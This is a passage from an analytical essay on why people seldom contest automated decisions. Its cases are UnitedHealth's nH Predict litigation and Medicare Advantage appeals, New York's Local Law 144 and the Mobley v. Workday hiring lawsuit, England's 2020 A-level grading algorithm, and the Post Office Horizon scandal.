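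In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about the development and use of nH Predict, the work of its internal AI review board and the incentives for staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code, data or rules. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for class action status and a projected trial-ready date of December 2027. The court has issued further scheduling orders since. Under the May schedule, a trial would begin more than four years after the complaint, too late to help patients who need a nursing bed within days.

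### Patients, doctors and hospitals

The federal figures combine appeals by patients with appeals by the doctors and hospitals treating them, so they don't show how many patients appeal on their own. Doctors and hospitals are usually in a better position to appeal because they submit the original request, have the medical records and see many denials. A hospital also has a financial reason to appeal, because a patient waiting for approval occupies a bed. The inspector general found that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average.

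Appeal rates fit the idea that people appeal more when more money is at stake. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities ($16,000 per stay), 31% for rehabilitation ($24,000) and 36% for long-term care hospitals ($43,000). The dollar figures are average payments in traditional Medicare, cited by KFF. Patients who need the costlier care are also sicker, which could also raise appeal rates. In traditional Medicare, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport but only 1.5% for medical equipment.

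The relationship between doctor and insurer may also affect how often denials are appealed. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of CVS's denials but 1.6% of Kaiser's. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may have less reason to fight its decisions, or they may settle disagreements before sending a request.

Doctors don't always take up a patient's case. In a 2023 survey by the American Medical Association, 78% of doctors said that prior authorisation sometimes led patients to abandon treatment. Some hospitals have responded by leaving insurers' networks. A 2024 survey found that 19% of health systems had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan the year before. Appeal statistics do not include these departures, just as they do not include YouTube creators' public criticism of copyright claims.

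Insurers may also learn to predict who will object. In December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to be appealed. They said the aim was to make the correct decision earlier, and the Senate report does not show that the company built such a tool. But if an insurer corrected only the cases it expected people to appeal, its appeal figures would improve much more than the overall accuracy of its decisions.

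Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 requests, and patients or doctors would appeal 180 of them. If a tool identifies 150 of those 180 and the insurer approves them at the start, 850 wrong denials and only 30 appeals remain. Errors fall by 15%, while appeals against them fall by 83%. Most of the patients still without care have nobody to appeal for them.

### Comparing AI with human reviewers

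For prior authorisation, the test outlined earlier would compare similar requests for the same kind of care, reviewed with and without an algorithm, and independent doctors would check a random sample of the denials.

The inspector general's report on nursing facilities comes closest to comparing AI with human reviewers. naviHealth handled half of all requests in the review and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed, only slightly above the overall rate of 95%. If people appealed naviHealth's denials as often as the others, insurers must have reversed roughly 92% of the others. These differences between companies don't show how AI compares with people, because naviHealth employs human reviewers and its competitors may use algorithms of their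 own.

Public data don't allow a better comparison because insurers report totals to CMS without separating types of care. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detail and expects to require it from all plans in 2027, but KFF thinks the data will take several years to appear. The inspector general has recommended that CMS also record which contractor handled each request, which CMS has neither accepted nor rejected. Even with these changes, the data would not show which decisions involved an algorithm.

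Patients may also not know whether AI was used in a decision, and if they don't, they can't react to the software as participants did in the vignette experiments. In 2024, CMS declined to require insurers to disclose the AI tools used in a prior authorisation decision because it judged that the benefit did not justify the extra work. In the Lokken case, the plaintiffs were still seeking a court order in 2026 to learn how nH Predict worked and what part it played.

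On 1 January 2026, CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a traditional Medicare pilot in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. It tests AI and other technology in prior authorisation for services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Because traditional Medicare did not previously require approval for these services, comparing the six states with the rest of the country will measure the combined effect of prior authorisation and AI. To isolate the effect of AI, CMS would have to introduce the same requirement elsewhere with human reviewers alone, and publish the appeals from both groups.

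## AI hiring tools: complaints in New York and lawsuits

A Medicare Advantage insurer must tell a patient when it refuses a treatment, and the patient's doctor has probably seen similar refusals. A rejected job applicant usually gets a form email or no reply. Applicants seldom know whether software scored them, who else applied or why the employer preferred someone else, so they often can't recognise that something went wrong, which is the first step towards a complaint.

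New York City requires employers to disclose their AI hiring tools. The city received two complaints in the first two years of enforcement. Over roughly the same period, one applicant's lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to thousands of employers, grew into a case that more than 15,000 people have joined.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that the tool will be used. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

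The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. None of the 700 rejected women could have worked this out from her own rejection. But the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that scores badly.

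Employers also have considerable room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The city's rules say it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can say its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, much as a European company can avoid giving people the right to contest automated decisions by having a manager sign each one.

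Of the 391 employers checked for *Null Compliance* (2024), only 18 had posted a bias audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Some of the others may have broken the law, but some may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and it is impossible to tell which from their websites. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker had found audits from 25 companies, two of which later took them down, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who has investigated AI hiring, told the news service that job seekers remained "none the wiser" about why they had been rejected.

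### Two complaints in two years

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it had received none by September 2024. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told the city council that there had not been a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue with an "education-first approach".

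The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the auditors counted only two complaints about hiring tools.

The auditors also tried to complain themselves, making 12 calls to 311, the city's general helpline. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), operators correctly sent three calls to the department that enforces the law, sent eight to the state Labor Department and told one caller to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that carries out bias audits and so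 has an interest in stricter enforcement.

Bad routing explains only a little of the shortage, though, and most of the missing complaints were probably never made. If the helpline had also lost three quarters of all real complaints, two recorded complaints would mean about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city of more than eight million people. Some people could also have complained online instead.

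The law's design helps explain why. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, publication or notice. To report a missing notice, applicants have to know that the employer used a tool, which is what the notice should have told them. Applicants who did get a notice can look for the audit, but if they find it, they have nothing to report under this law, even if the tool misjudged them. They would have to bring a discrimination claim instead. The notice also comes too early to help applicants notice errors, because City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires it at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool. The law doesn't require an explanation afterwards.

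Many respondents in the US survey by Treyger and colleagues said they would complain about a rejection by AI, but the researchers had told them that an algorithm was involved. Real applicants who never find out that AI was used are unlikely to make such a complaint.

### What the auditors found without complaints

DCWP once looked for violations itself, reviewing 32 companies and finding one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data they used and whether the company had posted the results properly.

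The 32 companies were not a representative sample, so the findings don't show that about half of New York's employers break the law. Timko and Schmidt explain that the companies came from lists, published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already posted audits. These companies had made some effort to comply. The sample left out employers that used a tool and posted nothing, and they may well be the worse offenders. The 17 findings are also potential breaches of the audit and disclosure rules, not findings of bias.

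Still, one careful reading of documents publicly available online turned up more leads than two years of complaints. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) advises employers that violations are often detectable only through structured reviews and that limited enforcement does not mean they are safe. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had done little to look for any.

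DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, track complaints better and get more help from the city's technology office. It declined the two recommendations most likely to reveal what the complaint system was missing, which were to research why it received so few complaints and to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

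### Enforcement in 2026

The department's approach changed in 2026 under a new mayor and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May, Levine told the council that the department was authorised to employ 561 people, more than ever before, but had only 409 (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). He listed cases over delivery workers' pay, employment agencies and hidden fees, but none under Local Law 144. By November, the department had a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities. The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

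A bill introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. This would deal with the misrouted phone calls. It would do less for applicants who don't know they have anything to complain about, although the office would also have to do public outreach.

Other states place more emphasis on disclosure. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when they use AI for certain employment decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to do so. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants what data a tool analyses, where the data come from and the tool's trade name. Cunningham and Witt note that legislators dropped an earlier requirement to state the main reasons for an adverse decision, so a rejected applicant in Connecticut will learn which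 product assessed her but not why she was rejected. The trade name could still be useful, because people rejected by different employers could discover that the same product had scored them all.

### How Derek Mobley came to sue Workday

Derek Mobley had to work out for himself that he had applied to all the employers who rejected him through Workday's platform. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. He says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026). He alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

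A rejection at that hour is good evidence that no person read the application. It is much weaker evidence of AI, because an employer can set up a simple rule that rejects anyone without a particular licence. Nor is it evidence of discrimination by itself, since software that screened everyone fairly would also reject people at night. Mobley noticed a pattern only because he had applied for so many jobs through one company's system, and someone who had applied for three would have had little evidence of one.

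Mobley filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, in June 2021 and later sued Workday in federal court in California. Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, but in 2024 the court let him proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

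Mobley relies on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended the harm. In the experiments on algorithmic discrimination, doubt that software can be prejudiced seemed to soften people's outrage, but Mobley does not have to show that it can. He does need statistics about other applicants, which his own rejections could not give him. Federal agencies have become less likely to collect those statistics for people like him. The EEOC deleted its guidance on AI and disparate impact, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement.

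### One vendor and thousands of applicants

On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Workday had argued that the applicants were too different from one another. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) considers whether the applicants faced a unified policy and whether Workday could be said to "recommend" candidates. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that Lin found the scoring and ranking amounted to a unified policy and the applicants were "alike in the central way that matters".

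The ruling allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who had until 7 March 2026 to join. More than 15,000 did. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says the collective is believed to include millions of people. Even if only one million were eligible, about 1.5% joined. That is a small share, but far more people than the two who complained to New York City. The comparison is loose, because the lawsuit covers the whole country and concerns discrimination itself. Much of the difference is probably because applicants to the lawsuit didn't have to notice a possible harm themselves. The lawyers told them that a particular product might have harmed them and asked them only to sign up.

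A shared vendor also makes a pattern easier to detect. If one employer's screening tool advanced 8 of 40 older applicants and 12 of 40 younger ones, the gap could easily be due to chance. If 500 employers used the same tool with the same results, the totals would be 4,000 of 20,000 older applicants and 6,000 of 20,000 younger ones, a gap that chance could not explain.

Workday disputes that the results can be combined in this way. On 10 November 2026, it asked the judge to break up the age collective and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says the case concerns three separate features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.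 It calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge".

This objection has some force, because the employers in the example above all used one tool in the same way. If half of them had switched it off, or if those that attracted more applicants who were older also had fewer vacancies, the combined figures could show an age gap that the tool did not cause. The plaintiffs would then need to compare similar jobs and separate the employers that used each feature from those that did not.

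Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective. To belong to it, they must show that the AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. An applicant can't tell this from a rejection email, so the lack of disclosure that kept people from complaining now helps the company's defence. Workday and its customers are much better placed to know which features were active for which vacancy.

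No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far have mostly concerned whether the claims can proceed. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that a judge considering a motion to dismiss asks whether the plaintiff would have a claim if everything in the complaint were true. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. The judge allowed the claims anyway and refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She had also kept the claims under California law in June. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that a hearing on the class actions is due in March 2027, almost six years after Mobley went to the EEOC.

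### Complaints about human recruiters

Applicants rejected by people rarely learn why, either. A recruiter can reject an applicant because of their name and send the same form email that every other rejected applicant gets. So the low number of complaints in New York doesn't show that AI made applicants less likely to object.

There is also no figure for human screening to compare with the two complaints. Local Law 144 lets people report a missing audit or notice, but it doesn't require either from an employer whose recruiters read every résumé. Discrimination charges would allow a better comparison, since applicants can file them over either kind of process. But applicants often don't know whether software was involved, so it is hard to divide the totals into human and AI cases. Calculating a contest rate for each would also require the number of rejections of each kind.

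The difference is clearer after somebody objects. In 2011, the US Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women who worked for Walmart, largely because the company had left decisions about pay and promotion to local managers, and the women could not show that those managers had used their discretion in a common way. If Mobley's 100 rejections had come from 100 recruiters, he would have faced a similar problem and would also have had 100 employers to sue. Because the employers used Workday's software, he could sue one company and, at least for now, challenge one policy.

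Automation may also leave fewer people at the employer who could notice a mistake. A recruiter who reads every application might wonder why older candidates keep being screened out, but one who reads only the first 20 names on a ranked list won't see the people further down and has no particular reason to suspect a problem.

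## England's 2020 exam grading algorithm

In August 2020, England's A-level pupils all received their grades on the same day, most of them set by an algorithm. They could compare results, whereas a job applicant rejected by software seldom learns how it treated anyone else. The government abandoned the algorithm within four days.

Pupils usually take A-level exams at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. In March 2020, Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled that summer's exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had advised holding them with social distancing. Williamson instead directed it to have grades calculated and to keep the overall results similar to those of earlier years.

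### How the algorithm set a grade

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Research suggested that teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict grades, and that their predictions tend to be optimistic. Ofqual therefore relied mainly on the rankings.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation, which used fixed formulas and no machine learning. For each grade, it predicted the share of a school's pupils who would reach that grade or higher in a subject:

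*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who had reached the grade in recent years, usually the previous three. *q* is the share of this year's pupils predicted to reach it, based on their GCSE results, usually earned at 16, and national patterns. *p* is the same prediction for the earlier pupils. If this year's pupils had better GCSEs than the earlier ones, the predicted share went up. *r* is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, taken from whichever period had fewer, so the adjustment shrank when many pupils had no records.

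The algorithm then assigned the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In Ofqual's worked example of a class of 35, the top three pupils get an A*, the next five get an A and the last pupil fails. A final national adjustment could move pupils close to a grade boundary. The grades the teachers had submitted made no difference in a class this size.

Strong pupils at schools with weak past results could lose out. Suppose a school has 20 maths pupils a year, and over three years none got an A* and 5% got an A. This year's class is the same except that one pupil has outstanding GCSE results instead of average ones. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, a pupil in the top tenth at GCSE has a 36.1% chance of an A*, compared with 0.5% for a pupil near the middle. Her results raise the predicted share of A*s by about 1.8 percentage points ((36.1 − 0.5) ÷ 20), or 0.36 of a pupil. This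 rounds to zero, so she can't get an A* even if her teachers are certain she would have earned one. Her results also raise the predicted share at grade A or above from 5% to 8.6%, or from one pupil to about two, so the classmate ranked second gets an A as well.

Ofqual knew about this problem before results day. Its chair, Taylor, estimated in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that it affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be roughly 1,400 at A-level. He said Ofqual could not determine in advance which of these grades to change and had planned to correct them through appeals. One exam board reportedly warned ministers that the problem was more than a few odd results.

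### Small classes

A school that has had three Latin pupils in three years offers little basis for predicting the next one's grade, so Ofqual used teachers' grades for small classes. It measured class size with an average (the harmonic mean) of the number of pupils this year and the total over the earlier years. If this average was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, only the statistical prediction counted, and in between the algorithm blended the two. For example, a class of 8 with 24 earlier pupils has an average of 12, so the teachers' grades would have a weight of 30%.

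Teachers were generally optimistic in their grading, so this rule favoured subjects with small classes. In Latin, 72% of schools had few enough pupils to use the teachers' grades alone, and the share of pupils with an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In maths, 9% of schools had classes that small, and the difference was 0.4 points. Private schools often had small classes, so they benefited more than large state colleges.

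### From results day to withdrawal

Scotland had used a similar system and dropped it on 11 August after protests. England published its A-level results two days later. The algorithm had lowered about 281,000 of the teachers' grades (39.1%) and raised about 16,000 (2.2%). Of all the teachers' grades, it lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more.

Pupils and teachers protested, and several pupils and the Good Law Project, a campaign group, began legal action. Schools had to appeal on pupils' behalf, and could not do so on the grounds that a pupil deserved a better grade. They generally had to show an error in the data or procedure, or an exceptional reason why the school's past results were a poor guide.

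After Scotland's reversal, Williamson had promised that pupils could also appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual had warned him that it might not be able to allow such appeals and still award valid grades. According to Taylor's account in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual published rules for these appeals at about 3 p.m. on Saturday 15 August, after agreeing them with Williamson's department. Williamson phoned that evening to object, the board met at about 10 p.m., and Ofqual took the rules down. By then Ofqual expected mock appeals to give 85% to 90% of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, while excluding a few who had no suitable mock result.

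Ofqual decided on Sunday to drop the algorithm. On Monday 17 August, Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that pupils would receive the higher of their teachers' grade and the algorithm's. The same applied to the GCSE results due that week. Few formal appeals can have been decided in four days that included a weekend, so public pressure must have been the main cause of the reversal.

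### Why people noticed so quickly

Pupils who had applied to university already had predicted grades from their teachers, so they could see at once when a result was lower than expected. They could also compare results with classmates the same day. By contrast, people in Australia with welfare debts calculated by income averaging received separate letters, and the government took more than four years to stop the practice.

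Schools had much more information than any one pupil. They could compare the algorithm's grades with the grades and rankings they had submitted and with their past results, so they could tell when it had marked down half a class. Teachers also had reason to object, because the algorithm had overruled their judgement. Pupils' university places depended on a quick correction, and Scotland's government had just reversed its own downgrades, which showed that backing down was possible.

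National patterns were public almost immediately. Ofqual's figures showed that the share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensives, and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. On 14 August, the Department for Education confirmed that the algorithm had reduced the share of pupils with at least a C by 10.42 percentage points in lower socioeconomic groups and 8.34 in higher ones.

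Taylor argued that the algorithm left private schools with a smaller advantage than the teachers' grades would have. That can be true even though private schools gained the most compared with 2019, because the two claims use different baselines. Either way, a pupil in a large college could reasonably object that the algorithm had ignored the grade her teachers gave her, while a pupil in a small class kept his.

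### Challenges in ordinary years

Pupils and schools often challenge grades set by human examiners. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* shows that in 2019 schools challenged 8.1% of A-level grades and exam boards changed 1.7%. The next table covers GCSEs, AS levels (a shorter qualification) and A-levels together. Its figures come from Ofqual's *Summer exam series 2019* (2019), *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project* for 2019/20 (2021) and 2020/21, and *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025).

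| Year | Basis of summer grades | Grades challenged | Grades changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| 2019/20 | Higher of teachers' grade and algorithm's | 0.45% | 0.08% |
| 2020/21 | Teachers' assessment | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2025 | Exams | 4.6% | 1.1% |

The appeal figures make 2020 look unusually quiet, although the protests that year were part of the biggest dispute over grades in years. Ofqual warns against comparing appeals in 2020 and 2021 directly with other years, because the rules were different. In 2020, there were no exam papers to re-mark, and after the algorithm was withdrawn, pupils could not appeal against a teacher's professional judgement. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) shows that more than nine in ten appeals that summer concerned mistakes in the data schools had supplied.

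The figures for ordinary years also show that people challenge some errors much more than others. In 2025, the most commonly challenged grade was a B at AS and A-level and a 3 at GCSE. Ofqual attributes the GCSE pattern to the importance of a grade 4 for further study and skilled jobs. Exam boards raised about 24% of the challenged grades and lowered fewer than 0.1%. Examiners presumably also make some mistakes in pupils' favour, but those pupils have no reason to ask for a review.

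### Unwelcome grades and wrong grades

Nobody can say how many of the algorithm's grades were wrong, because the pupils never sat the exams. Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 data, leaving out classes of fewer than ten. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, over 90% of its predictions were within one grade of the real result. But the test assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly, and a pupil can lose a university place over a difference of one grade.

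The teachers' grades were almost certainly too high overall. They would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a "good day".

Taylor gave MPs an example that helps explain how sensible individual predictions can add up to inflated results. Suppose 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A. Teachers who predict each pupil's most likely grade will give them all an A, but in a real exam about 200 would have a bad day and get a B. To match the usual results, an algorithm has to pick 200 pupils to mark down.

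If the rankings did not predict who would have a bad day, 160 of those 200 would have earned an A, and another 160 pupils would keep an A that they would have missed in the exam. The algorithm would therefore make 320 errors, compared with 200 if everyone got an A. It would make fewer errors than the teachers only if the rankings identified more than half of the pupils who would have had a bad day. Matching the national results can thus make individual grades less accurate.

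All 200 of the teachers' errors would be too generous, so no pupil would complain about them. The algorithm would give 160 pupils a grade that was too low and 40 a B that they would have got anyway. All 200 would have the same reason to feel cheated, so counting protesters would not reveal how many grades were too low.

This fits what happened after 17 August. The new grades were further from the usual results but drew less protest, and no pupil was worse off because each kept the higher grade. The change caused problems for other people. Some universities suddenly had too many students who had met their offers, and Durham offered incentives to those willing to wait a year. Pupils applying the following year would have to compete with people with more generous grades.

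Official checks did little to make up for the lack of complaints about generous grades. When teachers assessed pupils again in 2021, exam boards reviewed some of the 5.7 million grades and changed 195, lowering 179 of them (Booth, 2021, *Just 195 of 5.7m teacher grades changed after exam board reviews*).

Disappointment alone doesn't explain the protests. In 2019, 79% of university entrants missed their predicted grades without a comparable outcry, but they had sat the exams. Taylor concluded that people would not trust a system that gave them no chance to affect their result. In an earlier consultation, 89% of respondents had supported the aims of the statistical approach, but support collapsed once pupils saw their results.

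Taylor also thought that a "better" algorithm would not have been much more acceptable, and noted that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had all withdrawn similar models. This conclusion suits Ofqual because it shifts attention away from the design. Since the other countries' models were similar, their experience doesn't rule out a different design working better. Ofqual could, for instance, have contacted schools about likely anomalies before publishing the results. That would have spared some strong pupils a lowered grade, but most of the lowered grades would have remained.

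The protests were good evidence that students found the system unacceptable, but weaker evidence of how many grades were wrong. Specific complaints were more informative. If a school could show that a pupil was far stronger than any it had taught in recent years, it had identified a flaw that anyone could check against the formula. To estimate the overall error rate, Ofqual could have asked independent examiners to assess coursework and mock exams from a random sample of pupils.

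## The Post Office Horizon system and its branch operators

Unlike England's pupils, who could compare grades within hours, many of Britain's post office branch operators spent years believing that nobody else had trouble with Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office from 1999. Horizon did not use AI. Its faults could make money seem to be missing from a branch, and the Post Office expected the operators, most of them self-employed, to make up the difference. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

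Unlike the people in most of the earlier cases, the operators worked with the system every day. Many noticed something wrong as soon as it happened and reported it, but the Post Office did not believe them.

### How a key press created a shortfall

At the end of each accounting period, an operator counted the cash in the branch and compared it with the amount recorded in Horizon. If Horizon showed more than she had counted, the difference was a shortfall. A bug could therefore create a false shortfall by recording cash that had never arrived.

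The Dalmellington bug, named after a village in Scotland, could make Horizon record the same cash delivery several times. The High Court judge Peter Fraser examined it in his ruling on Horizon's reliability (Fraser (2019), *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). In October 2015, the Dalmellington operator was moving £8,000 from her main branch to a part-time one. When she arrived, she scanned the barcode on the cash pouch and confirmed the delivery, and Horizon added £8,000 to the second branch's account. The confirmation screen should then have closed. But if Horizon had automatically logged the user out beforehand, the screen could stay open, and every further press of the enter key recorded the same pouch again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so the operator, who had £8,000 in cash, appeared to be £24,000 short.

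Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches over about five years. Most had been corrected at the time, probably because another record showed how much cash had been sent. But each correction fixed only one branch's accounts, so the bug could still affect other branches.

### From the helpline to prosecution

An operator with an unexplained shortfall was supposed to phone a helpline. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales, said he and his staff called it 507 times in about three years, 85 of them about Horizon and balancing the accounts. He refused to accept liability for shortfalls he could not investigate, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003.

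Many operators recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. Some staff may have believed this, since each took only a fraction of the calls and could not see Fujitsu's fault records. Callers had no way to check, and an operator who thinks that thousands of other branches are balancing without trouble will naturally suspect herself or her staff. Felstiner and colleagues noted that such self-blame discourages complaints.

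Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. After a change in 2005, operators could pay it at once or "settle centrally", which turned it into a debt to the Post Office unless they separately phoned to contest it. They had to accept the figures before they could start the next trading period. An operator who could not pay might sign accounts showing the missing cash as present, hoping the error would correct itself. This exposed the operator to a charge of false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, said a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting over £36,000 after the Post Office dropped a theft charge.

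The Post Office ran most of these prosecutions itself. It demanded the money, investigated the operator and decided whether to bring charges, so an operator who blamed Horizon was complaining to the organisation that stood to lose if she was right.

Some Post Office staff did look for another explanation. *Post Office Group Litigation*, an earlier ruling by Fraser, describes how staff dealing with Pamela Stubbs, who had run her branch well for many years before a series of unexplained shortfalls, tried to get an explanation from Fujitsu. The Post Office called none of these staff as witnesses, so Fraser could not establish how many similar cases they knew about.

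Shortfalls also occurred when branches kept their accounts on paper, and some operators did steal. But an operator with a paper ledger could go back through the entries and find a mistake herself. Under Horizon, she could print only limited reports, while Fujitsu kept the detailed records of every transaction and key press.

### What Fujitsu and the Post Office knew

Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors and a much larger set of incident records. One entry concerned a bug, first identified at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, that could stop records made on one till from appearing on another, so that staff entered a transfer twice. In a 2006 email that Fraser quotes, a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the problem had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks.

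The Post Office knew about specific bugs by 2010. That year its staff met Fujitsu staff to discuss a fault at about 60 branches, in which a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's accounts but remained in the Post Office's central ones. According to the meeting notes, branches could lose confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and the bug could affect court cases in which operators disputed the figures.

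One of those cases came to trial within weeks. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, denied stealing £74,000 and blamed Horizon. Evidence at the public inquiry showed that a Post Office lawyer had received a Fujitsu report on the bug days before her trial in October 2010. The defence did not receive it. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Afterwards, the lawyer circulated an email expressing hope that Misra's conviction would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

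In 2013, a barrister working for the Post Office advised that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Lawyers for the convicted operators did not see this advice until 2020. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts remotely. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done so, and Fraser found that Fujitsu could do this without the operator's knowledge.

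Fraser concluded that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement was better but still had many bugs. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, is satisfied that Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*). His detailed findings on who knew what are still to come. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), published in July, he said the remaining five volumes of his report were "some months away" from being ready and that he was still notifying people he intended to criticise.

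### The presumption that computers work

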